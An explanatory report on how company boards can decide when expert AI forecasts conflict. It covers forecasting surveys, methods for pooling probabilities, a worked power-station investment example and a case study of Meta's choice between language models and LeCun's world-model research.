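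Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later classification of disagreements. Podcast guests are also a poor sample of experts, and people may not voice their values in an interview. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that the adversarial collaboration, which gave participants months to voice their values, also traced the dispute mainly to causal models and forecasts. Even so, the percentages measure how often each kind of disagreement occurred, not how much it mattered. A single difference over values could decide how a director votes, no matter how many causal claims she and her opponent agree on.

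Some opponents have worked out for themselves where they agree. In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint article by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a demanding form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments needed to understand much more about what AI companies were doing. They still disagreed about how soon that AGI was likely to arrive, but they supported some of the same policies. However, they chose to write together, and people writing a joint article naturally emphasise common ground.

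### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is meant to follow expert opinion over three years, with roughly monthly surveys that began in 2025. The second survey, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

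These experts expect AGI much later than the heads of AI companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

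The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The forecast Hassabis made in October 2026 implies that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029. His definition differs from the panel's, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of almost 30 years. The experts also answered in the spring, when Hassabis was still saying AGI could take up to five years.

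*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts, which leaves about half for each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts would help a board measure the disagreement but would not reduce each expert's uncertainty.

Members of the public expect slower progress, fewer accidents and less benefit, as the 2026 surveys show:

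| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

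In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI progress later than the experts did, but on software tasks they now expect it sooner. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts on the panel who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040 grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' estimates of AI's importance rose by about twice as much as the experts'. Nobody arranged a debate between the two groups in those nine months, so the changes probably came more from new evidence than from persuasion.

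The latest surveys suggest that much of what experts disagree about depends on how fast AI progresses. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year in recent decades.

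Small differences in wording can change what such surveys measure. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a writer called titotal, described the mistake, and the institute then revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

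A forecast question's wording can also exclude the event a company cares about. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The suspension did not count under the question's wording because Anthropic had already released both models.

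### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. The median expert had expected it in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Experts had given a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters 9.3%, to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a test of competition-style mathematics problems. Across these two results and those on two tests of knowledge and reading, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

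The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, so a board should give their near-term forecasts of AI progress somewhat more weight. It shouldn't treat the four results as independent confirmations, since they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The experts also expected faster change in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate than the superforecasters'. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

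Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though not by enough to show that it beat the trend rule. A board that pays for expert forecasts should also get a plain trend line and ask the experts to justify any departure from it.

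The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so picking the best forecasters would not have settled the argument about 2100. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

LEAP is newer, but an early result suggests that its panellists were also too cautious. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected rise had already happened.

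### When a board hopes for agreement

A board's own advisers may converge more than these participants did. The institute chose people for the adversarial collaboration because they were far apart, and 22 people are too few to represent AI experts in general. The study also had no comparison group that made forecasts without talking to opponents. Some of the small convergence might have happened anyway, because people with extreme views often give less extreme answers when asked again. In the subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) describe the study as exploring "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

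Participants had weak incentives on the questions that divided them most. They could not expect to collect a prize for a correct forecast about 2100, and those who kept their views to the end of the project lost neither money nor standing. Advisers inside a company often face the opposite pressure. Their pay and promotion may depend on a chief executive who has already decided, so they may agree too easily. If two advisers start far apart and agree by the end of an afternoon, the directors should ask what new fact or argument persuaded the one who changed position. If there wasn't one, the agreement probably reflects the chief executive's authority more than the evidence.

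Discussion is more useful for finding out what the disagreement is about and whether it affects the decision. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Before trying to settle the probabilities, directors can ask each adviser what the company should do if the other is right. If both recommend the same safeguard, the board can approve it immediately. If they don't, it can ask each to name an event in the next year that would change their recommendation, and record the answers with a review date.

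## Choosing when forecasts conflict: methods and a worked example

Experts usually still disagree after weeks of argument, and the board has to decide anyway. It can pool their forecasts into one probability using a stated rule, or look for a choice with a tolerable outcome whichever expert is right. An invented example shows when these methods lead to the same choice and when they don't.

Suppose the electricity company's board can build the whole power station now, build it in stages, or wait. The result depends on whether AI becomes able to do most office work unsupervised within three years, which would greatly increase demand for computing. The finance department estimates the gain or loss in billions of dollars:

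| Choice | Capability arrives | Capability does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Build in full | +20 | −8 |
| Build in stages | +14 | −2 |
| Wait | −5 | 0 |

Waiting loses money if the capability arrives, because customers leave for a rival. One adviser puts the chance that it will arrive at 5%, and the other puts it at 60%.

The expected value of a choice is the average of its two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of arrival, the expected value is 28p − 8 for building in full, 16p − 2 for building in stages and −5p for waiting. At 5% these come to −6.6, −1.2 and −0.25, so waiting is best. At 60% they come to 8.8, 7.6 and −3, so building in full is best. Waiting is best below about 9.5%, building in stages between there and 50%, and building in full above 50%. The board only needs to know which of these three ranges the probability falls in.

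### Asking the advisers again

The advisers may be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably affects the economy. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it.

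Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The power station needs paying customers, so both advisers should forecast widespread use rather than a laboratory demonstration.

Once the advisers agree on the question, the board can use the Delphi method. An organiser asks each expert separately for an estimate and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, and invites everyone to revise. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Delphi as a way to reach a reliable consensus, but this board doesn't need one. If the first adviser moved from 5% to 10% and the second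 from 60% to 45%, their forecasts would still be far apart, but staging would be the best choice under both.

Technical experts may also have little practice estimating probabilities. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore includes simple calibration exercises and a discussion in which superforecasters question the experts' reasons.

### Three ways to combine 5% and 60%

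The plain average is 32.5%. At that probability the expected values are 1.1 for building in full, 3.2 for staging and −1.6 for waiting, so the board should build in stages.

When advisers disagree, averaging their forecasts guarantees a lower squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, than choosing one adviser at random would give on average. If the capability arrives, the two advisers' squared errors average 0.53, while the averaged forecast's squared error is 0.46. If it doesn't arrive, the figures are 0.18 and 0.11. However, the averaged forecast never beats the adviser who turns out to be closer.

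Another method averages the logarithms of the odds (log-odds). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. For two forecasts, averaging the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 0.28, or a probability of 22%. This is lower than the plain average because the method gives more weight to forecasts near zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which forecasts of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, compared with a plain average of 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as taking experts seriously when they call something very unlikely. This helps if the low forecaster knows something the others don't, but it also lets one overconfident sceptic lower the result a lot.

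A third method multiplies the odds without taking the square root, which gives 7%. At that probability the board should wait. The calculation assumes that both advisers started from 50% and then saw separate evidence. If they both started from 10% instead, the first adviser's evidence halved that probability, the second's raised it sixfold, and the combined probability is 42%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method gives the correct probability. Plain averaging is correct when each adviser gives the probability for a different possible situation and the two situations are equally likely. For example, the first adviser may say 5% because she assumes that current AI methods are about to stall, and the second may say 60% because he assumes that they will keep improving as developers add computing power. Multiplying odds is correct when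 the advisers have independent evidence and the same starting point. Averaging log-odds is correct in narrower cases, such as when both advisers report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

The board should therefore ask the advisers how they arrived at their numbers. AI experts tend to look at the same published trends and disagree about what will happen next, which suits plain averaging better than multiplying odds. Ord, in his Forethought essay, likewise suggests that mixing the forecasts of three prominent experts is a reasonable approach.

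The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which scores improved when researchers averaged log-odds and then pushed the resulting probability further from 50%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combined repeated forecasts by an AI system, averaging log-odds did not consistently beat plain averaging.

### Weighting advisers by test results

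The board could give more weight to the adviser with the better record. The best-known procedure is Cooke's classical model, which Calleo (2026) describes and tries to correct in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The organiser writes test questions, typically 10 to 30, whose answers she knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that he thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low figure and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. If he judges his own uncertainty well, about one answer in ten will fall outside his range.

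An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' forecasts.

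Small differences on the test can produce very large differences in weight. Suppose each adviser answers 20 questions and their ranges are equally narrow. Four correct answers fall outside the first adviser's ranges and eight fall outside the second's, in each case half above and half below. The calibration scores are about 0.62 and 0.006, which gives the first adviser 99% of the weight. The pooled probability is then 5.5%, and the board waits. If the advisers' results were swapped, the pooled probability would be 59% and the board would build in full.

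In a study of political violence that Calleo re-examined, one of 15 experts received 98% of the weight. In another, on oil and economic growth, one of six received all of it. The standard score also assumes that the test questions are independent. In three studies with related questions, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

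This problem is worse for AI forecasts because the results that are easiest to check, such as language models' test scores, tend to rise together. The board should also include questions about construction costs, electricity prices and how quickly customers adopt new software.

Researchers still dispute whether weighting advisers by past performance beats weighting them equally on new questions. Sarma and colleagues add that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether technical knowledge or forecasting skill should count for more in predicting AGI. Capping each adviser's weight is a reasonable precaution. With a cap of 80%, the pooled probability is 16% if the first adviser has the better record and 49% if the second does, and staging is the best choice in both cases.

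### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn's example is a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Someone who goes by the visible sides might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. One side in six definitely has a star, so Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so Plausibility, what the evidence against does not rule out, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

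The second adviser's 60% could mean she has strong evidence on both sides, 0.6 for and 0.4 against. It could also mean 0.06 for, 0.04 against and 0.9 ignorance, since the ratio is the same. In the second case, a few months of research might change her forecast completely, which is a reason to delay the expensive part of the project.

Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which the concerned group's initial forecast of an AI catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics'. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much more evidence against it and the concerned group admitted to much more ignorance. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants the extra questions. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed.

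The results of combining such answers depend heavily on what the experts meant. Suppose the board's advisers assign 5% and 60% to arrival, and the remaining 95% and 40% are evidence against it. Dempster's rule multiplies the advisers' figures, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest, which gives 7%, the same as multiplying the odds. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance instead, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 62%. If the 95% and 40% are themselves ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 62% and a Plausibility of 100%.

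The same two forecasts can therefore support either waiting or building in full. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming. This variation is a good reason to ask experts the two extra questions, and not to apply these rules to forecasts from people who never answered them. Experts may also be less accurate at estimating Belief than probability, because they have had less practice. Lohn offers no rule for choosing an action once experts have answered.

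### Deciding without a single probability

The board could treat every probability from 5% to 60% as possible and choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value. The lowest expected value in that range is −6.6 for building in full, −1.2 for staging and −3 for waiting, so the board would again choose staging. The board should check before using Belief and Plausibility as the ends of such a range, because Lohn warns that they are not always bounds on a probability, particularly when sources conflict.

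This rule uses only the least favourable end of the range for each option. If the second adviser had said 20% instead of 60%, the lowest expected value would be −1 for waiting and −1.2 for staging, so the board would wait. Staging would still have the higher expected value at the plain average of 12.5%.

Minimax regret uses no probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the same outcome. If the capability arrives, building in full would have been best, so the regrets are 0 for building in full, 6 for staging and 25 for waiting. If it doesn't arrive, the regrets are 8, 2 and 0. The board picks staging because its largest regret, 6, is smaller than the 8 for building in full and the 25 for waiting. It would make the same choice if both advisers put the chance of arrival at 1%, even though waiting would then cost almost nothing on average and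 staging would cost $1.8 billion. Minimax regret makes most sense for a board that has no reason to trust either forecast.

### When the board cannot build in stages

Suppose the bank will lend only for a complete station. The board must now build in full or wait, and there is a single threshold, at about 24%. The choice of rule decides the matter:

| Rule | With staging available | Without staging |
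|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities (32.5%) | Stages | Build in full |
| Average the log-odds (22%) | Stages | Wait |
| Multiply the odds, starting from 50% (7%) | Wait | Wait |
| Best worst-case expected value, 5% to 60% | Stages | Wait |
| Minimax regret | Stages | Build in full |

Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the first three rules always give answers on the same side of 50%. A board whose only threshold is 50% can therefore use any of the three. But a large investment has a threshold of exactly 50% only by coincidence, and at other thresholds the rules can lead to different decisions.

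The board should choose its rule before the advisers report, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the answer they want. It should also try to restore the staged option. At 32.5%, staging is worth $2.1 billion more than the better of the other two options, and at 22% it is worth $2.6 billion more. The company could pay the bank up to $2.1 billion to accept a staged loan and be no worse off on either estimate.

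Errors that advisers share can also distort the average. Suppose the board hires a third adviser who relies on the same data as the second and also says 60%. Averaging the log-odds now gives 33% instead of 22%, which switches the decision from waiting to building, although nobody has produced new evidence. The board should divide the weight among separate bodies of evidence rather than among people. The second and third advisers would then share one vote, and the combined forecast would stay at 22%.

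Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar. They also treat the recent shift towards earlier AGI dates as a stronger signal because it appears independently in surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models. But the people behind those methods may influence one another. Using a range of forecasts doesn't remove this problem, since the true probability may lie outside that range.

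### Staged commitment and warning signs

To build in stages, the company commits early to the parts that are cheap or slow to obtain, such as land, permits and a grid connection. It then agrees what would justify paying for the rest. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for governments. They favour investments that are useful whether advanced AI comes early or late, such as building the expertise to test AI systems. They would time other measures by the relevant evidence, introducing security measures in response to demonstrated capabilities and help for workers in response to observed effects on jobs. But retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start on them before the job losses occur.

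The review gives conflicting advice about warning signs. Its summary recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter cautions against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. In that chapter, Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional examinations and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and that people dispute what a milestone means. But policy may have changed little because nobody had agreed beforehand what they would have to do when AI passed a milestone, which would be a reason to set triggers in advance.

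The board can respect both concerns by agreeing to meet within 30 days of a warning sign and vote on the next stage, without deciding in advance how it will vote. It should choose the signs carefully, because test scores go out of date quickly. The review's table of indicators puts leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, but another chapter reports a score of about 85% in February 2026. For an electricity company, signed contracts from data-centre operators are a more useful sign than any test of AI.

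The staged payoff of +14 assumes the warning comes in time. Suppose a missed warning costs the company the $2 billion first stage plus the $5 billion loss from waiting. At a 32.5% chance of arrival, staging then beats building in full only if the company misses fewer than about 31% of arrivals. Under the shortest timelines Sarma and colleagues consider, there may be little time to watch for signs. The board should ask both advisers when they expect the capability, as well as how likely it is within three years.

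Even with a timely warning, the company builds later than its rivals. If the delay reduces the staged payoff from +14 to +11, minimax regret switches to building in full, because the largest regret from staging rises to 9 while the largest from building in full stays at 8. Expected value at 32.5% still favours staging, by 2.2 to 1.1.

The example also assumes that the board's choice does not affect whether the capability arrives. This is reasonable for one electricity company but not for a large AI developer, whose spending on computing helps bring the capability about. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that are conditional on what the decision-maker does, so a developer's advisers would give a separate probability that the capability arrives under each option.

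The payoffs are estimates too, and they can matter as much as the forecasts. If the company could sell an unneeded station for $4 billion more than the finance department assumed, the loss from building in full would fall from $8 billion to $4 billion. The threshold between staging and building in full would fall from 50% to 25%, and building in full would become the choice under both the plain average and minimax regret. An executive who wants the station could get that result with an optimistic resale price, without changing either adviser's forecast, so someone with no stake in the project should estimate the payoffs.

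## Meta: a chief executive chooses between research programmes

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to building "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, with large language models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, thought such models would never reach it. Zuckerberg had to choose between two theories of how to build intelligent machines, with no date by which either would fail, whereas the electricity company's board was choosing between two forecasts and would know in three years which was closer. Zuckerberg held most of the shareholders' votes, so nobody at Meta could overrule him.

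### LeCun's case against language models

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. It answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting the next. LeCun proposed an alternative in a June 2022 position paper, three years before Meta's reorganisation, so his objections predate any grievance over it.

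In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) argued that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has a small probability e of introducing an error the answer cannot recover from, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

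He also argued that language models do not plan. They do a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas someone travelling from New York to Paris first chooses a flight, then a way to get to the airport, then where to find a taxi. LeCun wants machines to plan this way using a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. The machine would try sequences of actions in its world model and choose the one that best met its goal within fixed safety limits.

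A model cannot predict every detail of a video, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the present and the future into compressed descriptions, which can leave out unpredictable or irrelevant details. It then predicts the description of the future from that of the present.

His last argument is about data. A person would need 170,000 years to read the text that trained a large model in 2024, yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as such a model gets from text. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text," he said in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. The byte count overstates the difference, since most of what a child sees in one second repeats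 the second before. But the comparison still suggests that children learn a great deal from something other than text.

### The case for scaling them up

Supporters of scaling can also argue from the supply of data. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper answering LeCun, points out that next-token prediction needs only text, without sensors or labels, and that the internet supplies about 10 trillion tokens of it. An action-based world model needs records of what a machine observed, what it did and what it observed next, and Dubois estimates that there are about a billion of these. Nobody has recorded what children see together with their actions, even though they may see plenty.

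Predicting text well may also require a model of whatever the text describes. Researchers trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. Dubois argues that LeCun confuses the tokens a model produces with the representations inside it.

Dubois also argues formally that a language model can count as a world model. A world model consists of states, actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next, and a language model fits this definition if the states are texts and the only action is to add a token. But a useless language model would fit too, so the argument proves less than it seems to. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a practical example called WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts in words what each possible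 click on a web page would do before it chooses one. This is planning with a world model, though a web page is much easier to describe in words than a slippery plate. Dubois accepts that current language models can't plan in the physical world, but expects developers to make this possible by changing them gradually.

The argument from accumulating errors has held up worst. It assumes that a model cannot recover from a wrong step, but a model that repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes would get LeCun's 5,000-token answer right 95% of the time. LeCun's 2024 slides listed mathematics among the things language models were not good for. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved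 the Riemann Hypothesis*. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified it.

LeCun could reply that Lean catches mistakes and that nothing comparable does so in a kitchen. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the models over several months. The proof shows that long chains of reasoning can stay correct when something can check them, but it is little help in predicting whether a language model can learn to clear a table.

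### From Llama 4 to LeCun's departure

Meta released its language model Llama 4 in April 2025. Many outside testers could not reproduce the scores the company had published, as Briefly's *Yann LeCun* recounts. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle News. LeCun later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests, The Decoder reported.

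In June Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for $14.3 billion. It hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). In November LeCun told Zuckerberg he was leaving. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, to build world models.

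Journalists reported the investment, the appointment and the reporting lines at the time, but the account of Zuckerberg's motives comes only from LeCun. Briefly's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun was leaving to build a rival technology when he gave the interview, so his judgements of former colleagues should be treated with caution. His remark about the test scores deserves more weight because it fits what outsiders had found.

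LeCun could inform Zuckerberg, but neither reporting line gave him a veto. After June his manager was Wang, whom Zuckerberg had hired to pursue the opposite approach. LeCun said that Wang did not direct his work and added, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." This independence protected his research but gave him no say in where Meta spent its money. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) reports that he also called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", while granting that he learned fast. It is unclear what Wang advised before the deal, or whether any director heard LeCun's case.

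The two men were also answering different questions. LeCun was asking whether language models lead to human-level intelligence, while Zuckerberg had to decide what Meta should build next. In his slides, LeCun himself recommended language models for drafting text and helping to write code. Zuckerberg could have accepted all of LeCun's theory and still wanted a model that could compete with OpenAI's and Google's. Llama 4's poor reception didn't support LeCun's theory either, because the competitors that outperformed it used the same basic method.

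### Sixty-one per cent of the votes

Meta has ordinary Class A shares, and Class B shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, which gives him 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the stock, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on a website for responsible investors. He is also chairman. The directors could overrule or dismiss him, but he can vote them out.

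Class B shares carried about 66% of the votes present at Meta's annual meeting in May, based on the share counts the company reported (Meta, 2026). A proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it. Shareholders rejected the proposals from outside investors, Barchart reports. Some investors have asked Meta to move to one vote per share. According to a summary by Boardroom Alpha, management replies that the present structure lets the company think long-term, and that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight.

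Meta used such a committee in October 2026, when it created a third class of shares, which carries no votes. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) describes the procedure. A special committee of independent directors reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it, and the board approved it. An agreement with Zuckerberg restricts his sales of the new shares and allows further distributions of them only if the share price reaches very high targets. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which had 56.1% of the votes, then approved the plan by written consent. The law required no other shareholder's approval, and Meta held no shareholder meeting.

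Meta can now sell nonvoting shares to pay for AI, acquisitions and staff without diluting Mark Zuckerberg's control, as Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*. His majority was not in immediate danger, because Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling voting shares before he lost it, according to Gerut (2026) in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* that the company's forecasts imply it will need hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors who supply that money by buying the new shares will have no vote on how Meta spends it.

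A similar committee could examine the choice between research programmes. It could hear LeCun and Wang separately, hire outside specialists and ask what result would make Meta change course. But it could not impose its conclusion on Zuckerberg, so it would help only if he found it useful. The remaining checks on him are that investors can sell, which makes new capital more expensive, and that researchers can resign, as LeCun did. One advantage of founder control is that Zuckerberg could try again after Llama 4, when a board that feared its shareholders might have given up on frontier models.

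### Results by late 2026

The second attempt went much better. On 12 October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on an AI capability index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Meta kept both models proprietary, although it had released the Llama models openly.

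Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits an overhaul that began 14 months earlier and offers some evidence for scaling. The company compared Muse Wonder Full with an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. When the two models did equally well on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. Meta attributes this to its larger and stronger base model. If that is right, scale gives language models some of the flexibility that LeCun says they lack, but the evidence is a comparison of two models by the company that sells them.

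*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's AI agent, by late October. Zuckerberg said that Meta's investments were "paying off". Third-quarter revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, but that mostly reflects Meta's huge existing business, and Muse is free for most users. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending was $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that Meta expected $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that some of the newer AI investments would take longer to pay off (凤凰网, *Meta三季度营收646亿美元超预期，AI投资见效，发行无投票权股票1拆2*, 2026).

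AMI Labs has shown outsiders much less. A September TechCrunch report, summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), used the company as its main example of secrecy among companies building world models. Published research on JEPA is promising but small in scale. The model in *LeWorldModel* (2026) has only 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with billions in a typical language model. On a range of control tasks, it performed about as well as systems built on much larger models and planned up to 48 times faster. Its designers had to prevent "collapse", in which a model gives every input nearly the same description, making its predictions accurate but useless. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models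 brittle.

### Why one company's results settle little

Muse Wonder's success is weak evidence against LeCun, because he never said that language models would be useless. Suppose a director initially gives his theory a 50% chance of being right. She thinks Meta had a 70% chance of building a competitive model by October 2026 if he is right about the long run, and an 80% chance if he is wrong. The success should lower her estimate from 50% to 47%. AMI's silence should change it even less, since a company about a year old would probably have little to show under either theory. Meta's own record is another reason to give the success little weight. It failed with a language model in 2025 and succeeded with one in 2026, so talent, money and management must explain much of the difference.

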